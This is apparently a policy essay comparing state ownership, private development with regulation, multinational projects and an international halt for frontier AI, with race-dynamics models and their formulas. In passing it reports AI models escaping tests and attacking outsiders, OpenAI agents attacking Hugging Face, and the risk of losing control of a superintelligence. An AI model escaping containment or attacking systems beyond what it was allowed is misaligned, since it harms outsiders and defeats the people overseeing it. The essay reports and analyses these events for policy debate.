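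Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* repeats a count of one American reactor in 1957 and 112 by 1990. Since the first reactor came within about three years of the change in the law, the government monopoly probably delayed civilian power by less than the eight years it lasted. The column blames the industry's later troubles on regulations that raised costs ninefold. An essay in The National Interest (2025) instead credits the single federal regulator with helping nuclear power grow safely. Erwin gives no evidence that electricity would have become almost free.

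The AEC's record better supports the narrower claim that a state project founded for military reasons will put military needs first. It also shows the danger of letting one agency own, promote and regulate the same technology. The commission had to build weapons, encourage a civilian industry and protect the public from both. Erwin accuses it of lying about its bomb tests, and its environmental record eventually helped discredit nuclear energy as a whole. In the 1970s Congress disbanded it and gave nuclear safety regulation to a separate body.

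### Shares, vetoes and speech

Thierer's last argument concerns freedom of expression. The Trump administration has used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer argues that officials could similarly use shares in an AI company to influence its models' answers. He quotes President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, who warned fellow conservatives about "Central Government AI" with even more power over information and behavior.

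This worry extends beyond the free-market right. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), reads Trump's proposal for public stakes as a demand for a cut of the companies in return for leaving them alone. Masnick is open to spreading the wealth from AI more widely if that wealth appears. He also accuses technology investors of hypocrisy for attacking President Biden's mild, mostly voluntary AI policies and then keeping quiet when Trump asked for equity. Cowen (2025), in *Donald Trump's Worst Idea*, had made the related complaint that the president was making too many deals with American companies, from Intel to mining firms.

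Supporters of public ownership reply that governments already hold shares without controlling what companies say. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, reports that Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who propose a tax payable in shares, cite public pension funds such as California's CalPERS, which hold hundreds of billions of dollars in private companies. They also think conflict-of-interest rules passed by Congress would make a public fund more accountable than the president's own deals. This is a fair answer for small holdings, but a pension fund is usually one investor among many, and Bernie Sanders's plan would give the public half the votes.

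Officials can also pressure companies the government doesn't own. Thierer's most worrying example is Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and a comedian's jokes about Trump. The government owned no shares in those broadcasters, or in Anthropic when the Pentagon threatened to override the company's usage rules. This helps explain why supporters of private control usually oppose licensing as well as government ownership. A general law enforced by courts gives an angry official fewer chances to single out one company than licensing does.

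### A market in private regulators

Ball seeks a middle option between ordinary law and a government license. He thinks ordinary law is too slow by itself. If criminals use AI agents to defraud 10,000 people in a day, the police have to pursue every case, while the developer may have little reason to prevent the next day's fraud. But he also distrusts a single federal regulator. AI companies might capture it, and so might the professions that AI threatens. Lawyers, for instance, could press it to require a licensed lawyer to check anything an AI writes in their field.

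He would have several private regulators compete instead, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The plan works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a public commission. A federal version might include the heads of government science agencies, alongside members chosen by the president and Congress.
2. The commission licenses private bodies to write safety and security standards. Applicants must show technical ability and independence from the industry. The commission itself has no broad power to make rules.
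3. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year.
4. In return, victims can no longer sue the developer in tort (the branch of law that covers wrongful injury and loss) for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
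6. The commission checks the private bodies too, and can revoke the license of one that neglects its work. Every developer certified by that body then loses its protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. If one client of a careless regulator causes a disaster, all its other clients face consequences too. Ball wants standards that can cover a company's security, research practices and internal use of AI as well as its finished products, because a rule written for one generation of models soon goes out of date.

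Ball's plan limits this protection. Developers would still be subject to civil rights and consumer protection laws, and they would still be liable for their own use of their models, including when a model escapes from a test and attacks outsiders. The victims of the escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 could therefore still sue. Ball would also accept a version in which the protection ends once property damage passes a threshold, such as $500 million, or deaths pass some number.

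Ball admits that his system could suffer from corruption, excessive caution, inertia and needless complexity. Much of the necessary expertise would have to come from AI companies, so he suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting how many may have worked in the industry. A harder problem is that the commission might never dare to revoke a private body's license. If the three largest developers all chose the same body, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Joining is also voluntary, so a reckless developer could stay out and risk being sued.

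### What California adopted

A California bill, SB 813, proposed a version of this idea. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, as the bill's source. Under the 2025 version, the state attorney general would have designated private regulators for three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* notes that certification might have protected developers in court.

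The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 keeps the private inspectors but drops the reward. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. No company has to hire one. If someone sues a developer, a passed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

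This is better for victims than Ball's plan, but it gives developers much less reason to take part. They might still take part for their reputation, which Ball thinks matters a great deal to companies selling AI to banks and other regulated businesses. A good audit might also help them persuade a jury that they had been careful.

The inspectors' independence remains a problem. The California law lets them take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. An inspector may still want to be hired again, and may need the company's own technology to do the work. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the model METR used for the analysis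 came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

### Liability, insurance and competition as restraints

Some of the best evidence against trusting AI companies comes from their own founders. Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out that the people who started OpenAI, and later Anthropic, feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and then came under the same market pressures. Defenders of private control can answer that the founders' distrust is a reason for outside rules, which do not require public ownership. They can also say that an open market let the critics start a rival company. But that rival must also raise money and win customers, so its arrival does not remove the pressure that worried its founders.

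The main weakness of private control is that a company does not pay for much of the harm it does to outsiders. Liability is supposed to make it pay. Ball agrees that developers should pay for some of this harm, but he does not want courts to hold them responsible for everything their customers do. A telephone company is not liable just because a swindler used the telephone. He thinks AI will be just as basic a technology, with so many uses that almost any misuse might count as foreseeable. Juries without technical knowledge would set the safety standards, and lawyers would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

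One weakness in the comparison with telephones is that a telephone company, unlike an AI developer, has no way to make its product refuse to help with a fraud. Ball's own paper lists monitoring for illegal requests and making safeguards harder to break among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If a developer can prevent a misuse cheaply, liability gives it a reason to do so. Ball would rely instead on annual audits, which work only if the standards are good and the auditors are strict.

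Liability also fails in the worst cases because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to a CNBC report that Techdirt quotes. If a company of that size took a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $50 billion. Its owners could lose only the company, so their expected loss would be about $8.5 billion, or 17 percent of the expected harm. These odds and damages are invented, but the gap grows as the possible damage increases. A catastrophe that killed most people might also leave no courts to enforce liability.

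Insurance could help with smaller risks. An insurer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. But it must estimate how often accidents happen, and nobody has a long record of AI disasters. Ball describes how uncertainty about lawsuits caused a panic among insurers in the 1980s, when vaccine makers, airplane makers and day care centers struggled to buy coverage. Congress created a separate compensation program for vaccines. About 85 percent of its money goes to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary tort cases. Nuclear power also needed public help, because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised government money for damage beyond what the insurers would pay.

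Competition mostly protects customers. A company whose model gives bad answers or leaks private data will lose business to a better competitor. But it may lose nothing if a criminal uses its model against a stranger, since the stranger was never a customer and the criminal is satisfied with the model. Competition can even discourage companies from protecting strangers if safeguards are expensive or annoy paying customers.

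Foreign theft is another case where a company's interests and the public's differ, because the developer loses its trade secrets but the country may lose much more. Ball's private regulators could include security in their standards, and he supports a proposal to speed up federal permits for data centers that meet strict cybersecurity rules. Both measures would leave the companies in private hands, but neither would do much about the leaks of training methods that worried Aschenbrenner.

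Ball warns that governments can weaken security too. Chinese hackers broke into American telephone networks at least partly through access that the law requires for police wiretaps. He fears that government controls built into AI chips, like those Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, would give hackers a similar way in. That risk is a good reason to be careful about how the state gets involved, but the companies would probably still need its help against a determined major power.

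## Shared control, a multinational project, or no project

A company that accepts government guards and inspections but stays privately owned is already under both state and private control. Many analysts expect US policy to settle on such a mixture. Some people instead want several countries to build frontier AI together, and others want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers can show that people could control it.

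### Control without ownership

According to the soft nationalization thesis, a government wants to know about dangerous AI models before their release, keep them from foreign spies and use them in its own agencies, but has little use for an AI company's consumer products. It can pursue each aim with a specific measure, such as a reporting duty, background checks on staff, limits on who may buy a model, or a priority claim on computing power. Under this thesis, US officials will add such measures as their worries about national security grow, and will take over a company only if everything else fails. There would then be no clear point at which regulation became nationalization.

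This prediction is plausible because a takeover would be expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the cost in the trillions of dollars. He adds that technology companies account for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so a government that stopped them from profiting from AI could bring down the whole stock market.

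The Cairo Review divides the likely American path into three stages:

- **Visibility.** Developers have reporting duties, which also cover the size of their computing clusters, and officials evaluate their models.
- **Conditional permission.** Officials gain a say over some training runs and releases, for example by deciding which customers may use a model that is good at hacking or biology.
- **Operational integration.** Companies run classified projects in secure buildings, come to depend on military and intelligence contracts, and do government work first when chips or electricity are short.

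It expects a formal takeover to become a serious option only if these measures disappoint the government, or after a crisis.

Events in mid-2026 did not follow this order. Visibility was still voluntary under the June executive order, but the government was already using conditional permission. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* that Anthropic shut off access to its Mythos and Fable models in June to comply with an export control directive. It received clearance to restore access at the end of the month, after addressing officials' safety concerns. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to a source quoted by Ziady (2026) in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Some operational integration had also begun, with Anthropic engineers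 working inside the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, on cyber operations against China. These look like three kinds of control that can grow at the same time, rather than successive stages.

The best argument for shared control is that it lets a government deal with a particular danger without damaging what makes the companies productive. Researchers keep their employers and shares, most customers keep their products, and private investors still pay for the next model.

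Shared control makes it unclear who is responsible, as in the dispute over Fable 5. A company cannot know in advance what will satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whom to blame if a bad model is released. The Cairo Review also predicts that foreign customers who fear losing access to American models will turn to Chinese ones with freely available weights. The US government would then have less control over who uses powerful AI.

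According to the same analysis, four kinds of event could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a company's models, or a Chinese breakthrough. People who expect full nationalization argue that the legal and financial obstacles look large only in normal times, because a government convinced that superintelligence was close and dangerous would probably find the money and pass the laws. If they are right, soft nationalization may last only until a government becomes convinced of this.

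### What a 5 percent stake would control

On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. According to Ziady, OpenAI's executives suggested that other leading American developers give the same share. The shares would go into a fund similar to Alaska's oil fund. Avcioglu adds that Altman had first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. When the report came out, talks on the 5 percent plan were at an early stage, nobody knew whether the other companies would agree, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress.

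President Trump liked the general idea. He had called public stakes in AI companies "a beautiful thing" and said he should have asked for more than the 10 percent of Intel that the government took in August 2025. But the government invested $8.9 billion in Intel, whereas OpenAI was apparently offering its shares in return for goodwill.

A 5 percent stake with ordinary voting rights and no special terms would not let the government appoint the chief executive, order a safety test or stop a release. Yet the same government had just delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without owning any part of either company. Its influence came from export rules and from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with it. A shareholding might add some informal influence.

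The payments would also be small. $42.6 billion divided among roughly 340 million people is about $125 each. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $6 a year. Shares in the other developers would increase that amount, but it would probably stay far below the $1,000 a year that Bernie Sanders's office promises from half the industry.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, explains why a company might still offer a small public stake. AI companies are unpopular with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and concentrated wealth, and a public stake would let the companies say that they share their gains. It could also cost them less than strict regulation or a forced breakup. But a government may be slow to investigate a company it partly owns, the same conflict of interest that weakens Bernie Sanders's plan.

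Kalash therefore wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, rather than the ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have limited or no voting rights, and the company would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law and no promise of a bailout. These protections are sensible, but such a stake, like the nonvoting shares Kim mentions, would do very little to prevent a catastrophe.

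India's government supplies public computing power to domestic developers, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return for public support. This would be a clearer bargain, because the public would receive shares for something specific it had provided.

### How China steers private companies

China already directs private AI companies without owning most of them. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. Officials review companies' cybersecurity, set rules for their data and require them to register their models. They also give informal instructions, some through the Communist Party. The state draws private developers into national projects by buying AI services, allocating computing power and having state-owned companies build large computing centers. These forms of influence give Beijing less reason to seize companies.

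The Chinese state also has a reason not to seize the leading AI developers, which need elite engineers, commercial customers, contact with foreign researchers and freedom to experiment. A seized laboratory might lose its best people and fall behind even if the state gave it all the chips it wanted. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirmed the important place of private companies in the Chinese system, and official AI plans emphasize attracting talent and reforming pay.

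State steering of AI does not necessarily mean military use. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that China's AI developers are deeply involved in its arms industry, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use models from US companies. A lack of public evidence proves little about a secretive military, but it is a reason not to equate state influence with military work.

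Beijing might take harder measures if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious accident or political unrest, or if there were a threat of war over Taiwan. It might also act if the United States crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese companies moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, the Cairo Review predicts tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure.

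The Chinese example shows that a state can direct private frontier developers while they still compete with each other. It is weaker evidence that this makes AI safer, because the state also uses its control for economic growth and political censorship. Too many instructions could also drive away the talent the system depends on.

Steering can also look like state control from abroad. Chinese analysts see Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that American companies serve the state, while American analysts often regard Chinese companies as effectively nationalized. This gives each side a reason to tighten control over its own companies. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The body could include China, and it would inspect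 AI development rather than carry it out.

### Two plans for a multinational project

A multinational project would have several governments build frontier AI together. Two detailed plans disagree about whether the United States should take part.

Belfield proposes a partnership of the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The allies might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He models it on the F-35 fighter jet program, in which the United States leads and allies share the cost according to how much access and work they want. He acknowledges that program is notorious for delays and overspending.

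In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose building frontier AI without the United States or China. The group, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford, addresses countries it calls "bridge powers", which have strong AI research but lack the money and computing power to stay at the frontier alone. The plan has no fixed list of members, but most of the infrastructure it counts on is European.

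Its best argument is that these countries otherwise face a bad choice. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data or cut off their access. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Using freely available models is cheaper, but governments may stop companies from releasing them once they become dangerous enough. The US directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026 made the fear of losing access more credible. A foreign government could have built public services on those models and lost them through a decision it had no say in.

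#### Computing power

Belfield's partnership would include the countries that dominate chip production. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are both essential to the supply chain. Members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a pilot model on it. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Chipmakers might eventually sell their newest products to the project first, or only to the project. Private developers would then have to join or work on smaller models, though no law forbade them to compete.

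The bridge powers would start far behind. In October 2025, the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, according to figures cited by Abecassis and colleagues. China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, or about 7 percent of the American total. The European Union plans five large centers with more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be a large increase, but they would have many other users, and American capacity is growing too.

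Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $500 million in 2025, and that the cluster for it will cost about $21 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but a frontier developer may need several such runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues also warn that their projections are unreliable. Their plan therefore relies partly on finding better methods instead of trying to match American spending.

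The plan is also meant to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, so it shows how many might have ties to a bridge power, not how many would return.

A bigger problem is that the project would run on American chips. The US government could block their sale, so a project meant to reduce dependence on the United States would at first need its permission. Abecassis and colleagues accept that ending this dependence would require separate investment in chipmaking.

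#### Who decides

Belfield considers giving each member a vote or requiring unanimity, but he expects the US government to reject both because it could be outvoted or face deadlock. More likely, it would make the decisions itself after informing or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object later and leave if they were ignored.

One of his main safety arguments is that a joint project would take fewer reckless risks because several governments would have to see and discuss the evidence. That argument is weaker because the cluster would be on American soil under American guard, so an ally that left in protest could not take it. The ally's best remaining leverage would be over future chips. The Netherlands or Taiwan could do real damage by withholding supplies, but Australia could do much less.

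Abecassis and colleagues would let appointed managers act quickly under the oversight of member states. Members could contribute money, data, staff or computing power and receive proportional rights to the models. The founding members would settle the details. The proposal therefore leaves open how to decide whether to release a model when members disagree about its safety, which is the decision that matters most in an emergency.

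#### Legitimacy

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He puts the national project first for security. Private development ranks first for feasibility because it already exists, and the allied project ranks last. These rankings are his own judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

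He argues that a multinational project would be more peaceful because a rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack from a group. One president could secretly decide to use advanced AI against China, but it would be hard to win over several governments and companies in secret. The project could also share some test results with China to reassure it. But the plan would still shut China out and deny it the best chips. Since the US would make the final decisions, China might see little difference between this and a US national project with foreign funding.

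The bridge powers have a stronger claim to speak for countries outside the two superpowers, but their project would add another competitor near the frontier. Belfield concludes that a project of allies without the United States would be a poor second choice for them. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could contribute a great deal to it, but they rely on American military protection against China.

### The case for building nothing yet

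In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories. Bengio's support for both this ban and the bridge-power plan shows that someone can want a public project for advanced AI and still oppose building superintelligence now.

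The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, makes the fullest case for a halt. Its researchers argue that nobody knows how to give an AI system reliable goals. An automated process shapes a model's behavior by adjusting billions of numbers, instead of engineers writing it line by line, and nobody can say with certainty how the model will act in a new situation. If such a system became superintelligent, people could lose control of it, meaning that they could no longer correct or stop it when it acted against their intentions.

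Supporters of a halt think the argument over state or private control does not address the main danger, because a well-intentioned public agency would be no better than a company at controlling a system that nobody knows how to control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures on four risks. In its ratings, "lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

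| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project does better than private companies at preventing misuse, because fewer people would have access to the models. Barnett and Scher rate it worse on war and lock-in, and give both arrangements the highest risk rating for loss of control. These ratings are the judgments of two people who favor a halt. Their comparison also assumes that a halt works, while allowing that the other arrangements may go badly.

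How much the choice of owner matters therefore depends on how likely loss of control is. If it is unlikely, the choice matters a great deal, because misuse and abuse of power become the main dangers. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

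### How a halt would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty that the United States and China would lead through an executive council. Other countries would join because of incentives or pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

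The treaty would work through five main rules:

1. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations.
2. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would be free.
3. Governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.
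4. Researchers could not work on methods that lead toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.
5. Members would use diplomacy and sanctions against countries that tried to build superintelligence, and could go further if those failed.

The upper limit is below the scale of some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using models that already existed, and developers could still make specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

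The ban on research is needed because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 operations five years from now could match one that uses 243 (3^5) times as many today. A fixed limit on operations would soon stop very little, and repeatedly lowering it would eventually subject home computers to inspection.

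The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving control problems and have agreed on methods that work. A single, globally monitored project might then build superintelligence with great care. They admit that governments lack the will for such a treaty now, so they propose starting with smaller steps that make each country's AI work more visible to the others.

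### When self-interested states would stop

Critics often say a halt is impossible because each country would gain by racing while the other stopped. Roussel and colleagues test this claim with a mathematical model of two states, in work that has not yet been peer reviewed. Each state can race or pause, and only racing risks catastrophe. A racing state moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control and everyone suffers.

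The model gives a safe victory a value of 1. C is the cost of losing control on the same scale, so a C of 2 means that catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. W is how much better it is to win safely than to let the other side win safely, from 0 to 1. P is a state's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, and s is the chance that a racing state's victory is safe, here 0.85. If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

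C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. It equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ stands for technological uncertainty. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races:

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. Between those values, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Both states may therefore believe AI is dangerous enough to make a halt attractive and still race, because neither trusts the other to pause.

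The problem is different when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. It should pause once C reaches about 1, because its lead gives it room to be careful. The other state will keep racing until C reaches about 3.7, because racing is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, the leader's caution gives its rival a chance to overtake it.

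A moratorium becomes easier when winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold for equal rivals drops from 1.6 to 0.8. A moratorium also becomes easier when σ, which measures how much luck decides the winner, is higher. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one side always succeeds.

The same feature makes the model more favorable to a moratorium than it first appears. The "moratorium" is only a delay, because when both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence with perfect safety. Pausing would be less attractive if scientists never found a safe method. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker and ends when somebody wins, and its authors acknowledge both limits.

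Governments' choices depend on how serious they think the risks of AI are, and Roussel and colleagues argue that their concern is growing. They cite expert statements, polls, international summits and the institutes that governments have founded since 2023 to test AI for safety. One poll, by the Future of Life Institute, found that 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was proven safe. Two of the seven researchers behind the model list the same institute as an affiliation, though anyone can check their formulas. Government concern can also fall. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump had revoked long before they wrote the paper.

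### How much state power a halt needs

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). A treaty with China would address the concern about China's advantage but make the concern about bureaucracies more serious.

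Measured by how much governments would have to control, halting frontier AI development needs more state power than nationalizing it, and for longer. A US takeover would involve a handful of companies, while a halt would require governments around the world to search for chips, inspect data centers, question researchers and restrict what they study. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. The restrictions might also have to cover any other route to superintelligence that looked promising.

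Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites, control exports and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow laws and international oversight could limit the abuse. They mainly argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, with few ways to stop them from ruling permanently.

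That is a strong answer if superintelligence is near. A halt would give governments broad inspection powers but no superintelligence, while a successful national project would give one government a superintelligence. But if superintelligence is many decades away, people would live under inspections for a long time and get little safety in return. Barnett and Scher themselves give a halt a medium rating for lock-in.

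Their low rating for war is harder to accept. The draft treaty does not specify what members would do if sanctions failed against a country determined to build superintelligence. The obvious next step would be sabotage or an attack on that country's data centers, and a country with nuclear weapons might fight back. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might consider abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

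## Whether one project or several makes catastrophe less likely

If frontier AI development stopped worldwide, no one would need to choose who should build it. If it continues, supporters of a single state project and supporters of competing companies disagree first about how many projects there should be. Supporters of a state project say competition makes developers careless, while supporters of competing companies argue that a single American project would only make China hurry. Economists and political theorists have modeled both claims, and the models are most useful for showing what each claim has to assume.

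### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gains by finishing first, and precautions slow it down, so each has a reason to skimp on them. Here, "race" means any competition that gives every developer this incentive.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make disaster more likely. Both effects are strongest when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. A very skilled team can take some precautions and still win, but if skill hardly matters, teams get ahead mainly by skipping precautions. The danger also increases when teams know more about where they stand, perhaps because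 teams that discover they are nearly level have the most to gain from dropping a precaution.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the developers as firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays success.

If the industry's total money and chips stay the same but more firms share them, each firm has more rivals to beat and moves part of its budget from safety to speed. The industry as a whole then spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

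With few firms in the market, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it. Above a critical number of firms, the risk is so high that the expected value becomes negative, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

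Suppose, for illustration, that whoever builds AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses four times the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 1, winning has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.5. If a rival wins at the same risk, the firm gets no prize and its expected value is −0.3 × 4, or −1.2. Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than let a rival win. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever wins, so it drops out of the comparison, as it also does in Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025).

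The result depends on a shared hazard, meaning a catastrophe that would harm every developer, whichever one caused it. If firms could escape the harm by not racing, some would stay out of the worst races.

Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as suggesting combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. This is an argument for consolidation, which a government could bring about by allowing mergers, without owning any of the firms.

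Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm can also gain by waiting to learn from a rival's deployment, and then too few firms enter. This restraint probably works better for ordinary accidents than for a shared hazard, because a firm can learn little from a rival's mistake if it destroys both of them.

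### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competing companies might advance AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

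A capable model poses a risk for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. A slower lab therefore knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to risk at that level. Delay is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra months add.

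Three racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule instead sets the same share for capability research at all three labs, chosen to maximize their combined expected payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
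|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In month 69, a research share of 0.06 percent would still leave research with more computing power than the labs had in total at the start. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so by then it would have grown almost 2,900-fold.

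The large gap arises because a racing lab demands much more in return for a month's delay. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay buys. Under a common rule, the labs accept the month if

V ≥ r

where r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much they dislike waiting for their payoff. A racing lab accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The discount rate becomes Nr because each lab bears only one Nth of the hazard its speed adds. The other term arises because a lab that arrives earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. For three labs, with r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the racing lab's requirement is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the requirement under a common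 rule.

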